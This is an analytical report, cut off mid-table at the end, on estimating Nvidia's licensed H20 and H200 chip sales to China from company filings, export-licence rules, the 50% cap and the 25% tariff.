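# Tracking Nvidia Chip Volumes in China After Licensed Sales Reopened

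## What is being counted, and where does a licensed chip sale leave a record?

Data-centre AI chips are processors for training and running AI models. This work is mostly multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers, so the chips do many of these calculations at once and have fast memory mounted beside the processor. Operators wire thousands of them together in a single building. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-selling ones, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them.

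Since October 2022 the United States has required an export licence to sell the most capable of these chips to China. US officials said their main concern was military use, including weapons design. Gordon (2025), in *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China*, describes the wider aim as keeping an American edge in strategic technology. An export licence is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, to send a specified product to specified buyers. It allows a sale without requiring one, so Nvidia can hold licences for chips that nobody in China buys, as happened on a large scale in 2026.

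The two chips that matter most are the H20 and the H200, both from Nvidia's Hopper generation, a 2022 design. Nvidia reduced the H20's performance to comply with the US limits of 2023 and sold it mainly in China. Washington stopped those sales in April 2025 by requiring a licence, then reopened them that summer and asked for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the full-strength H200 to China, for 25% of the revenue. Beijing discouraged most purchases or withheld approval for them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that on 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that shipments had stopped, after $2.4 billion of sales in the quarter just ended. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, adds that Nvidia left Chinese data-centre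 revenue out of its next forecast.

Converting the $2.4 billion into a number of chips requires a price per chip, and converting that number into computing power requires a common unit.

### The chips and their common unit

US export rules measure a chip's speed by its total processing performance, or TPP. *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues, 2026) traces the measure to an October 2023 BIS rule. In simplified form, TPP is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

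| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 0.15 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 1 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 1 |

The H100, Nvidia's standard Hopper chip, is the unit of comparison. DataCrunch's *NVIDIA® H200 Instances and Clusters Available* lists both the H100 and the H200 at 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. DataCrunch rents out chips rather than making them, so its figure should be checked against Nvidia's. Nvidia (2024) advertises 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the H200. That number includes sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the advertised speed by skipping zeros, and TPP excludes it. Halving 4,000 and multiplying by 8 gives 16,000, which matches 15,832 allowing for rounding. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations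 a second, so its TPP is 2,368, about 15% of the H100's.

The memory figures for the H200 come from the same Nvidia datasheet, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* also lists them. They matter because TPP ignores memory. When a model is answering users, the chip often spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so the H20, which has more bandwidth than an H100, performs well above its rating of 0.15 on this work. The H200 also beats its rating of 1. Nvidia claims it runs language models at up to twice the H100's speed, but that is a vendor's best case, from tests where the H200 used its larger memory to handle two to four times as many requests at once. H100-equivalents are a fair measure of raw arithmetic, but they don't show well how useful a chip is for serving customers.

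### One chip, seven chances to count it

An H200 sold to a Chinese internet company could be counted at seven points between the licence and the server rack.

| Stage | Record | Who holds it | What the public sees, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence approved | Application and licence | BIS, Nvidia | No individual licences; general remarks in Nvidia's quarterly filings |
| Order placed | Purchase order, any advance payment | Nvidia, the buyer, any middleman | Press reports, on no schedule |
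| Chip made | Production and stock records | TSMC, Nvidia | Nvidia's total stock, three to five weeks after the quarter ends |
| Shipped | Test certificate, US import and export declarations | Testing lab, Nvidia, US authorities | Monthly trade totals by product category, about five weeks after the month ends |
| Billed | Invoice and revenue entry | Nvidia, its direct customer | Quarterly revenue, three to five weeks after the quarter ends |
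| Landed | Chinese import declaration | Importer, Chinese customs | Monthly totals by product category, about three weeks after the month ends |
| Installed | Equipment register | Data-centre operator | Nothing on a schedule |

The order of the rows is a convenience. Nvidia often makes chips before it has a licence or a buyer for them.

BIS knows the **approved volume**, the number of chips that its licences allow. It has detailed information on each application, including the remote users who might rent the chips, but US law keeps licence applications confidential, so outsiders have to rely on Nvidia's description. Nvidia disclosed in its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the report to investors for the quarter to 26 April, that since February it had held licences for "small amounts" of H200s for specific customers in China. It did not give the amounts or name the customers.

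Orders are even harder to see. When a buyer pays in advance, Nvidia's accounts include the payment only in a single total for all customers worldwide, so nobody can pick out a Chinese order. That total was $297 million at the end of April 2026, up from $160 million in January.

Nvidia's inventory figures don't show how many of each chip it has produced. In April 2026 it held $25.8 billion of inventory, including $9.2 billion of finished goods, with no split by chip. Nvidia tends to name a model only when it writes some of that stock off. Its filing for the quarter to 26 July reports a $0.4 billion charge over the half-year for H200s and H200 supply commitments that it no longer expected to need (Nvidia, 2026). Dividing that charge by a sale price would not give the number of unsold chips, because the charge is based on what Nvidia pays its suppliers rather than what customers pay Nvidia,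 and part of it covers commitments to buy rather than chips in stock.

The licences require the H200 to be inspected in the United States before it goes to its buyer, so chips from Taiwan go there first and incur a 25% import tariff on arrival. This creates American customs paperwork that a direct flight from Taiwan to China would not. However, individual declarations are confidential, and the published trade statistics combine the H200 with other goods in its category. Nvidia disclosed that in the quarter to July it shipped "a fraction" of what the licences allowed, worth less than 1% of its data-centre revenue. That revenue was $89.0 billion, so the shipments were worth less than $890 million, and possibly far less.

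The **billed volume**, the chips Nvidia has recorded as revenue, is the best documented of the seven because securities law requires the company to report revenue and auditors check its annual accounts. But Nvidia records a sale when control of the goods passes to the customer, which can happen before they reach China. The billed volume can also include chips that customers have not yet paid for. Nvidia's customers of all kinds owed it $40.7 billion in April 2026.

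The **landed volume**, the number of chips that have physically entered mainland China, can therefore be lower than the billed volume, with the difference still in transit or in a warehouse elsewhere. Chinese customs officers see each declaration, but the public sees only category totals. After import, tracking the chips depends on the data-centre operator, who has no duty to tell the public whether a chip is running, in storage or already resold.

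### From dollars to chips

Because the best public record is in dollars, most estimates of chip numbers rest on two small formulas:

- units = revenue ÷ average price
- H100-equivalents = units × (TPP of the chip ÷ TPP of an H100)

At $27,000 each, a price from a reported order book, $1 billion of H200s is about 37,000 chips. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so that is also about 37,000 H100-equivalents.

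| Price per H200 | Chips for $1 billion | Change |
|---|---|---|
| $21,600 (20% lower) | about 46,300 | +25% |
| $27,000 | about 37,000 | – |
| $32,400 (20% higher) | about 30,900 | −17% |

If Nvidia gave large buyers an undisclosed discount, the estimated chip count would be too low. Because the estimate divides by price, this error would be larger than the overestimate caused by a surcharge of the same size.

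For the H20, the second formula matters most. Assuming a round price of $12,000, $1 billion buys about 83,000 H20s, more than twice the number of H200s it would buy. But those H20s amount to only about 12,500 H100-equivalents (83,000 × 0.15), a third of what the same money buys in H200s. A headline that counts "chips sold to China" without naming the model can therefore be badly misleading.

The price also has to cover the same goods as the revenue. Nvidia sells Hopper chips both singly and on boards of eight, and buyers may buy networking equipment with them. If some of the $1 billion paid for switches and cables, Nvidia sold fewer than 37,000 chips. The 25% tariff doesn't change the revenue figure, because Nvidia books tariffs as a cost and reported that it had been unable to pass any of this one on to its customers.

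### Nvidia's calendar

Nvidia's financial year ends on the last Sunday in January. It is named after the year in which it ends (Our World in Data, 2026), so nearly all of fiscal 2027 falls in calendar year 2026. The quarters of fiscal 2026 ended on 27 April, 27 July and 26 October 2025 and on 25 January 2026. Those of fiscal 2027 end on 26 April, 26 July and 25 October 2026 and on 31 January 2027.

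A quarter usually has 13 weeks, but the last quarter of fiscal 2027 has 14. If weekly revenue stayed the same, the extra week would raise that quarter's total by nearly 8%.

Nvidia publishes its results some weeks after each quarter closes. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025) shows that it filed its accounts for the quarter to 27 April 2025 on 28 May, and Nvidia's *Quarterly Results* (2026) gives 26 August as the release date for the quarter to 26 July. Both dates were 31 days after the quarter closed. Results for the quarter to 25 October 2026 came out after 23 days. The wait is longer for sales made early in a quarter. A chip billed on 27 July 2026 did not appear in the results until 17 November, 113 days later, and then only as part of a total. The quarterly figure cannot show whether the $2.4 billion of sales came steadily or in one burst before the halt.

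### Three meanings of "sold to China"

A sale can have a customer based in China, an invoice addressed to China, or goods located in China, and any of these can be true without the other two. The China line in Nvidia's accounts is therefore not the value of the chips that went there.

Nvidia sorted its revenue by billing address until the third quarter of fiscal 2026, when it switched to the location of the customer's headquarters, according to the note *Segment Information* in its annual report for that year. It later restated older quarters on the new basis. For the quarter to July 2025, Gordon reported $2.8 billion billed to China. The headquarters method gives $3.99 billion for the same sales, over 40% more.

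| Quarter ended | Customers based in China or Hong Kong | Billed to China | Hopper data-centre chips shipped to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July 2025 | $3.99 billion | $2.8 billion | No H20s to Chinese customers |
| 26 April 2026 | $4.55 billion | Not reported | None |
| 26 July 2026 | $7.88 billion | Not reported | Less than $0.89 billion |

As the middle row shows, Nvidia took $4.55 billion from customers based in China or Hong Kong in the quarter to April 2026, while shipping no Hopper data-centre chips to China. In the next quarter, at least $6.99 billion of the $7.88 billion came from something other than licensed H200s. Nvidia does not break that remainder down by product, but it could include gaming cards or chips for data centres that Chinese companies run abroad. Applying the formulas above to the full $7.88 billion would give about 290,000 H200s, nearly all of which were never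 sold under licence.

The headquarters measure can also miss sales, because it assigns revenue to the place where the direct customer, the firm that buys from Nvidia, is headquartered. If a Taiwanese manufacturer buys H200s and builds them into servers for a company in Shenzhen, the revenue counts as Taiwan's.

Billing addresses were also a poor guide to where the goods went. In the quarter to July 2025, customers invoiced in Singapore accounted for $10.1 billion of revenue, but Nvidia said the products were "almost always shipped elsewhere". It also said that 99% of the Singapore revenue from export-controlled computing chips came from customers based in the United States.

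For licensed sales, the most useful numbers are Nvidia's separate figures for Hopper shipments to China, including the $2.4 billion. They track the chips more directly than the China revenue line in its accounts, but they are still the seller's figures rather than import records. Nvidia's revenue table also includes Hong Kong in China, but Hong Kong has its own customs system, so a chip delivered there has not entered the mainland.

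## What did the 2025 H20 ban and its reversal reveal about volumes?

Until April 2025 the public knew the size of the H20 trade mainly from analysts' estimates. *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban* (Lim, 2025) cited an estimate that $12 billion of H20s were shipped to China in 2024. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put that year's sales at around 1 million chips, according to *Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips as China demand surges, Reuters reports* (2025). Within seven weeks of Washington stopping the trade, Nvidia had told investors the dollar value of the H20s it had sold that quarter, the value of those it had failed to deliver, and how much more it expected to lose.

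### Six days in April

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China, and on 14 April it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed both messages in a securities filing on 15 April and warned of up to $5.5 billion in charges. Nellis and Freifeld, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, reported that the Commerce Department confirmed the rule late that day and said it also covered the MI308, a comparable chip from AMD.

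The 2025 H20 ban was technically a licence requirement, but it was unclear whether BIS would grant any licences. Nvidia assumed demand had gone and wrote off stock.

The government said it was concerned that Chinese buyers might use the H20 in a supercomputer, because the chip exchanges data very quickly with its memory and with neighbouring chips. Its computing speed was not the concern, since its total processing performance (TPP) is only about 15% of the H100's. According to Nvidia's next quarterly filing, the new requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its bandwidth to other chips or a combination of the two. Nvidia therefore could not have avoided the requirement by reducing the chip's computing speed.

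The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that supported the restriction, argued that Chinese firms were probably building such machines already. It said the internet company Tencent, for example, had put H20s into a data centre that trained a large model, and that this "very likely" broke US rules on Chinese supercomputers. This was the think tank's inference, not a regulator's finding. The example does point to a limit of sales figures, which don't show how many chips a single owner has wired together.

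Nvidia also needed a licence to export H20s to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips were going to a third country. Revenue from licensed H20s therefore comes from Chinese companies, but it is not by itself proof that the chips entered China.

### What a loss makes public

Nvidia's revenue table combines all its data-centre computing products in one line, so it doesn't show sales of individual products. A large loss is much harder to hide, because US securities rules require companies to report material write-downs, those big enough to matter to a reasonable investor, within four business days of concluding that they need them. The fourth business day after the government's first notice was 15 April. The rules don't require a breakdown by product, but Nvidia could hardly have explained a charge of this size without naming the H20.

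The final charge was $4.5 billion, less than Nvidia had warned, because the company reused some of the materials. About $1.9 billion covered H20 stock that Nvidia already held, and $2.6 billion covered orders it had placed with suppliers.

In its results of 28 May, Nvidia (2025) added three sales figures:

- $4.6 billion of H20s sold during the quarter, before the requirement took effect
- $2.5 billion that it had been unable to ship in the same quarter
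- $8.0 billion that it expected to lose in the next quarter

The $4.6 billion is the most reliable of these figures because it is recorded revenue. The $2.5 billion is Nvidia's estimate of what it would have shipped without the ban. The $8.0 billion is Nvidia's forecast of a quarter's sales that never took place. Nobody outside the company could check that forecast, and Nvidia wanted the controls relaxed.

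Converting these dollar amounts into chip counts requires a price per chip. Dividing the analysts' $12 billion for 2024 by SemiAnalysis' 1 million chips gives $12,000. Both inputs are round estimates, and they may not cover exactly the same sales. The price would be $10,000 if Nvidia shipped 1.2 million H20s for that money, and about $14,000 if it shipped 860,000.

| | Chips at $10,000 | Chips at $12,000 | Chips at $14,000 | H100-equivalents at $12,000 |
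|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sold before the ban: $4.6 billion | 460,000 | 383,000 | 329,000 | 57,000 |
| Left unshipped: $2.5 billion | 250,000 | 208,000 | 179,000 | 31,000 |
| Expected loss, next quarter: $8.0 billion | 800,000 | 667,000 | 571,000 | 100,000 |

So Nvidia sold between 329,000 and 460,000 H20s in the roughly ten weeks before the ban, with the range due entirely to the price used. Adding the middle estimate to the 1 million sold in 2024 gives about 1.4 million chips, which together have the arithmetic speed of roughly 207,000 H100s. This total omits sales in the first 26 days of 2025, because Nvidia's quarter began on 27 January. It may also include some chips sold outside China, because Nvidia's $4.6 billion figure covers all H20 sales. That share was probably small, since Nvidia designed the H20 primarily for the Chinese market.

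The disclosures also show how fast the trade had been growing. Without the ban, H20 revenue would have reached $7.1 billion in the quarter to April, compared with an average of $3 billion a quarter in 2024. With the $8.0 billion for the next quarter, Nvidia had been heading for $15.1 billion in six months, more than analysts had estimated for the whole previous year. Nellis and Freifeld attributed the demand to Tencent, Alibaba and TikTok's owner ByteDance. These companies wanted chips to run low-cost models from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek, and the H20 is best suited to answering users' requests.

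That pace may not have been normal. Buyers may have been stocking up because they feared a ban; analysts told Lim that they were not surprised when it came. The pace was also uneven within the quarter. Nvidia sold about $63 million of H20s a day in the 73 days up to 9 April, while the unshipped $2.5 billion implies about $139 million a day for the remaining 18 days. Hardware companies often deliver a lot at the end of a quarter, so the jump could reflect the delivery schedule more than new demand.

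The China line in Nvidia's accounts could not have shown the size of the stoppage. Revenue billed to China fell from $5.5 billion in the quarter to April to $2.8 billion in the next one, a drop of about $2.8 billion before rounding. Nvidia's later headquarters figures imply a fall from about $9.7 billion to $4.0 billion, or $5.7 billion. The lost H20 sales were worth $4.6 billion, so the billing measure understated the loss by 40% and the headquarters measure overstated it by more than 20%.

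### Licences in exchange for 15%

In mid-July 2025 Nvidia announced that it would resume H20 sales to China. Fortune (2025) reported that Washington had pledged to remove the licensing restrictions, but the licence requirement stayed in place and the government promised to grant licences under it.

The promised licences took several weeks to arrive. On Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on 27 August, Kress, then its chief financial officer, said the government had begun reviewing applications in late July. Kress said "a select number" of Chinese customers had since received licences, but Nvidia had not yet shipped them anything. Fortune (2025) dated the first licences to July, while Nvidia's own quarterly filing put them in August. Later on the call, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, spoke of "many licenses". Neither executive said how many chips the licences covered,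 so the approved volume for the H20 is unknown.

In August, it became public that the government wanted 15% of the proceeds from both Nvidia and AMD. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the arrangement as a model for other companies that hoped to sell sensitive technology to China, according to Fortune (2025). But it rested on officials' stated expectations, and Kress pointed out on the August call that the government had published no regulation to put it into law.

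That was still true in November. Nvidia told investors that officials by then expected a share of "15% or more" from licensed sales of its products in general. The August wording had covered only the H20. In December, President Trump set the share for the H200 at 25%.

A regulation would have faced an obstacle in the US Constitution, which forbids taxes on exports: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In 1998 the Supreme Court applied this clause to a charge on cargo passing through American ports. The government defended the charge as a fee for using the harbours, but the court held that it was a tax when exporters paid it, because it rose with the value of the cargo and not with the services a ship used. A 15% share of revenue also rises with value.

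Defenders of the arrangement could call it a bargain rather than a tax because Nvidia agreed to pay, but that is not very convincing if the company can't get a licence otherwise. A better defence is that TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so an H20 flown from there to Shanghai never leaves an American state. But a separate law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, bars the government from charging fees for handling licence applications. Nvidia warned investors that any request for a percentage could expose it to litigation, raise its costs and help competitors who did not have to pay. It also had a reason not to sue, since it wanted the licences.

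The lack of a regulation also meant there was no independent record of sales. A formal levy would have needed rules on which sales counted, when the money was due and which agency collected it. If that agency had published its receipts, anyone could have divided them by 0.15 and checked the result against Nvidia's reported revenue. Without such receipts, the only evidence of licensed H20 sales was what Nvidia chose, or was obliged, to tell its investors.

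### Close to a million chips for sale

What was known about supply that summer pointed to a rapid recovery. Nvidia ordered 300,000 more H20s from TSMC in late July, according to two unnamed sources in a Reuters report carried by Business Day as *Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips for China, boosting TSMC production* (2025). One of them said strong Chinese demand had persuaded Nvidia not to rely on its existing stock alone. Reuters put that stock at 600,000 to 700,000 chips. Together, the stock and the order totaled 900,000 to 1 million H20s, about as many as Nvidia had sold in all of 2024.

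Nvidia's accounts provide a rough check on the stock figure. In the quarter to July, the company sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China. It had written those chips off in April, so the sale allowed it to reverse $180 million of the charge, according to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025). If the chips had cost Nvidia $180 million, their cost was about 28% of the sale price, or about $3,300 for a chip sold at $12,000. Dividing the $1.9 billion write-off for stock by $3,300 gives about 570,000 chips. A sale price of $10,000 gives about 690,000. Part of the stock may have been unfinished, and suppliers may have delivered more chips after April, but the result is close enough to the reported range to make the anonymously sourced figure believable.

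The $650 million sale was a surprise. In April the industry analyst Richard Windsor had thought Nvidia unlikely to find buyers in other markets for such a limited chip, Mobile World Live reported. At $12,000 each, the sale amounted to about 54,000 H20s, all to one customer outside China that Nvidia described as "unrestricted". An estimate of China's volume that included every H20 leaving the factory would have been too high by that number. The $180 million was a reduction in Nvidia's costs, but Fortune described it as additional revenue, which would imply a sale of only 15,000 chips.

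On the August call, Kress said that Nvidia might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter to October if geopolitical issues eased. At $12,000 each, that is between 167,000 and 417,000 chips. Kress actually said that Nvidia "should" ship this amount, which the published transcript corrects to "could", and the slip shows how easily a possible volume can be mistaken for an expected one. Kress told an analyst that the range reflected the licences received so far and the supply that Nvidia had ready. Customers were interested, but what they would buy was still undecided. Nvidia left the H20 out of its official forecast for the quarter.

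That caution proved right.

| Quarter ended | H20 revenue | From China-based customers | What Nvidia had thought possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2025 | $4.6 billion | Not reported separately | $7.1 billion without the ban |
| 27 July 2025 | About $650 million | None | $8.0 billion without the ban |
| 26 October 2025 | About $50 million | About $50 million | $2–5 billion if tensions eased |

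Fifty million dollars buys about 4,200 H20s, which together have the arithmetic speed of about 600 H100s. That amount is 2.5% of the low end of Kress's range, and the chips are less than 1% of those Nvidia reportedly had in stock. If the government collected its 15%, it received $7.5 million.

H20 sales were less than 0.1% of Nvidia's $57.0 billion revenue for the quarter. A company that size would not normally disclose sales this small, but Nvidia did because investors had been following the H20 since the April charge. The ban was therefore still leading Nvidia to disclose H20 sales six months later.

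Nvidia placed the TSMC order for 300,000 chips before BIS had granted the licences. The order turned out to be the most misleading of the summer's signals, because a headline about Nvidia "ordering" chips for China is easy to read as a Chinese purchase. It showed what Nvidia hoped to sell in the following months. It was also a hedge, since chips take months to make and a company that waits for firm demand may have nothing to deliver. The stock on hand would have covered $7 billion to $8 billion of sales, more than the top of Kress's range, so the extra 300,000 chips made sense only if Nvidia expected demand to return to something like its level before the ban.

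### Why the buyers stayed away

On Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on 19 November, Kress said that sizable purchase orders "never materialized" because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China.

Chinese authorities had started putting pressure on Nvidia almost as soon as sales reopened. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, hidden functions that would let an outsider locate a chip or shut it down. In August Bloomberg reported that officials had advised Chinese companies against using H20s, especially for government or national security work. On 15 September China's antitrust regulator announced a preliminary finding against Nvidia. In October the Financial Times reported that customs officers at major ports were checking shipments for Nvidia chips, including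 smuggled ones.

The regulators announced the summons and the antitrust finding, but the advice to companies and the customs checks are known only from newspapers citing unnamed sources. No published text shows which companies the advice covered, how strict it was or when it took effect. The American licences are also confidential. Outsiders therefore could not see how many H20s Washington allowed or how many Beijing discouraged, and had only Nvidia's $50 million in H20 sales as a measure of the combined effect.

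Beijing's official reason was security, and the worry had some basis. Members of the US Congress had proposed requiring chipmakers to build certain features into their products. Nvidia linked these proposals to China's questions about the H20 and told investors that the questions had discouraged customers from buying. The company denied that its chips contain back doors. Security explains the timing less well. Chinese companies had bought the H20 for more than a year, and a back door would be just as dangerous in the million or more chips already sold as in new ones. The reported advice was about further use and purchases.

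Another reading is that Beijing wanted to protect the market for Chinese chips. In April, Marc Einstein, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Lim that export controls would "hasten China's desire for more sophisticated domestic semiconductors". China had put another $47.5 billion into its state chip fund the year before, and Huawei was already selling AI chips to compete with Nvidia's. Nvidia has also told investors that the Chinese government encourages customers to buy from domestic competitors. Every H20 sold was potentially an order lost to a Chinese chipmaker, which would explain why officials turned away a chip that Chinese companies had been buying in large numbers.

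A third possibility is that China was bargaining. Einstein expected chip controls to feature in any trade deal between the two countries, and Kress described the issue in August as "going back and forth between the governments". The antitrust finding fits this reading best. The regulator objected that Nvidia, by obeying US export controls, had offered Chinese customers degraded products and so discriminated against them. In its view, this broke the conditions on which China had approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. By complaining about inferior chips, China was at least partly asking for better ones. Buyers who expected a much better chip within months also had little reason to fill their data centres with H20s, and Huang said in August that there was "a real possibility" of selling China chips from Blackwell, the generation after Hopper.

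These motives can all be true at once, and sales figures can't separate them, but the figures do count against competition as the main cause. Nvidia had been on course for $7.1 billion of H20 revenue in the quarter to April, but made only $50 million in the quarter to October, even with hundreds of thousands of the chips in stock. Chinese chipmakers were improving, but they are unlikely to have replaced almost all of that supply within six months.

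A shortage of US licences is a more serious rival explanation, because nobody outside BIS and Nvidia knows how many chips the licences covered. If they covered only a few thousand, $50 million might have been close to the limit. Kress's statements make that unlikely, because the $2 billion to $5 billion range took the existing licences into account, and in November Kress blamed a lack of orders without mentioning a licence shortage.

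In its August quarterly filing, Nvidia warned that it might be unable to create a competitive data-centre product for China that the US government would approve. In its November filing, it wrote that it could not deliver one approved by "both the USG and the Chinese government".

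## What does the H200 rule require to be recorded, and who can see it?

The US government published both a licensing rule and a tariff for the H200, whereas it never put its 15% share of H20 sales into a regulation. Together, the H200 rule and tariff create paperwork for every shipment, and almost all of it goes to BIS or customs officers.

### From presumed refusal to case-by-case review

President Trump announced the H200 sales on 8 December 2025. ArcaMax quotes his social media post on the terms: "$25% will be paid to the United States of America." BIS released the rule on 13 January 2026, and it took effect two days later.

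Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it refused them unless there was a strong reason for an exception. The new rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaces that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well within both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, the other chip named in the rule, only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-centre chips are too fast to qualify.

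The easier treatment applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Chips sent from other countries and transfers within China still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The rule also keeps that presumption for Chinese companies' data centres abroad. A licensed H200 should therefore ship from the United States to a named user in China.

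### Nine certifications

The rule requires the applicant to certify or supply nine items to BIS through its online licensing system. The applicant must first get some of the information from the Chinese recipient.

| Condition | Document it creates | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| US sales and specifications | Number of units shipped for use in the United States; the chip's speed, memory and power figures | Nvidia |
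| Sufficient US supply | Certification, with data, that exports will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity | Nvidia |
| 50% cap | Evidence comparing computing power sent to China with computing power sold in the United States | Nvidia |
| No military use | Confirmation covering the buyer, the use and anyone with remote access | Nvidia |
| Customer checks | Description of how the recipient screens its own customers | Chinese recipient |
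| Remote users | List of intended cloud customers from China, Russia and five other countries | Chinese recipient |
| Cloud services | Verification that the recipient will not pass trained models to undisclosed users | Nvidia, through the recipient if necessary |
| Physical security | Description of security at the recipient's site | Nvidia and the recipient |
| Independent testing | The laboratory's name and address; a test certificate before export | Testing laboratory |

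The testing condition applies to every shipment. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and hold no stake in any party to the sale. It must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than stated in the licence application. It can test a sample from each batch, and the rule doesn't require its certificate to include the number of chips in the shipment. To get a count, BIS would need the exporter's electronic export declaration, which lists the quantity, value and licence number.

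The supply condition requires Nvidia to show that sales to China will not make American customers wait longer for any of its advanced chips, and that factories will not use capacity for Chinese orders that they would otherwise use for American ones. To show this, Nvidia has to give BIS commercially sensitive data on orders and production that investors never see. The condition still applies after approval, so Nvidia must not fill a Chinese order that would delay an American one.

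The conditions on customers were an early obstacle. Freifeld (2026), in *Nvidia’s AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions*, reported on 4 February that the government had been willing for about two weeks to license H200s for ByteDance. Nvidia had not accepted the customer-screening terms as drafted, according to a person familiar with the matter. Government approval of a sale therefore does not always give Nvidia a licence it can use.

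These terms are so detailed because a company can use an H200 over the internet without owning it. A ban on military buyers would achieve little if a cloud provider could rent the same chips to a military laboratory. The provider therefore has to list its intended users from the seven countries. It must also agree not to give undisclosed users the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of models trained on the chips. BIS would learn far more about who uses the chips from these lists than from any sales figure, but the lists describe intentions at the time of the application, and a cloud provider's customers change all the time.

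None of the nine certifications covers what happens when a chip arrives in China. The rule doesn't require proof that the chip has cleared customs, or a later report that it is running where the buyer said it would be. Individual licences may carry such conditions, but BIS does not publish them.

### How the 50% cap works

The cap limits China to half of what American customers have received. If Nvidia has shipped 1,000,000 H200s for use in the United States since the chip's launch, China can receive at most 500,000.

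| Situation (invented numbers) | Shipped in the US so far | Most that China may receive | Already sent to China | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First application | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 0 | 500,000 |
| After 300,000 exports | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 |
| After 200,000 more US sales | 1,200,000 | 600,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |

The cap is cumulative, has no annual reset, and rises with every American sale.

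The introduction to the rule describes the cap in terms of shipments, but the binding text uses aggregate TPP, a measure of computing power. For a single model the result is the same, because every H200 has the same TPP. A million H200s total 15.8 billion TPP, and half of that is 7.9 billion, or 500,000 chips.

The two measures would give different limits if BIS let a company combine several models. For example, a company might have sold 100,000 fast chips with a TPP of 16,000 each and 100,000 slow ones with a TPP of 8,000 each in the United States. A cap on the number of chips would let it send China 100,000 fast ones. A cap on computing power would let it send only 75,000, because half of its American total is 1.2 billion TPP. The rule compares exports with American sales of "the same advanced computing commodities", which suggests that BIS should treat each model separately.

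This also means that chips designed for China can hardly use the new route. Nvidia sold few if any H20s to American customers, so a limit of half its US sales allows almost no exports. The H200 qualifies in large numbers because Americans bought it first.

The text is unclear about how to treat chips that BIS has approved but Nvidia has not yet shipped. With a limit of 500,000 and no exports so far, two applications for 400,000 chips each would both pass if BIS looked only at past exports, even though together they would exceed the limit by 300,000.

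### Collecting the 25% as an import tariff

The day after BIS released its rule, Trump signed a proclamation imposing a 25% tariff on a narrow group of chips. The proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), presents the tariff as a way to protect American chipmaking and does not mention sales to China. But its technical definition closely fits the H200, covering chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second. The H100 has the same TPP but is not covered because its memory is slower. A second range fits AMD's MI325X.

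The licensing rule and the tariff work together:

1. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan.
2. Nvidia brings it to the United States, because the licence requires testing there and covers only exports from there.
3. On entry, customs officers collect 25% of the chip's declared value.
4. The laboratory tests the shipment, and Nvidia sends the certificate to BIS.
5. Nvidia exports the chips to the Chinese buyer.

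A company that only passes goods through the United States can normally avoid duty by keeping them in a foreign-trade zone, which counts as outside the customs territory for duty purposes. If it does pay duty, it can normally claim a refund, called drawback, when the goods leave. The BIS rule requires testing inside the customs territory, which appears to rule out using a foreign-trade zone, and the proclamation does not allow drawback.

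The proclamation exempts most chips bound for American users from the tariff, including those for large data centres, research, startups, government use and several other categories. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* says the duty falls on chips not intended for use in the United States. An American laboratory could presumably have tested the chips in Taiwan. Testing them in the United States is easier for BIS to supervise, but it also exposes them to the tariff.

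An import tariff is legally safer than the H20 arrangement, because the constitutional ban covers only export taxes. A challenger could still argue that an import duty aimed mainly at goods that will be re-exported is effectively an export tax. A tariff also helps anyone counting chips, because customs officers record each payment.

A 25% duty on the full sale price of the $2.4 billion of chips Nvidia sold in the quarter to October 2026 would be $0.6 billion. However, customs officers charge duty on the declared import value, which can be lower. If Nvidia buys the chips from a manufacturer or related company for less than the Chinese customer pays, the government receives less than 25% of the sale.

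| Declared value as a share of the sale price | Duty on $2.4 billion of sales | Government's share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $600 million | 25% |
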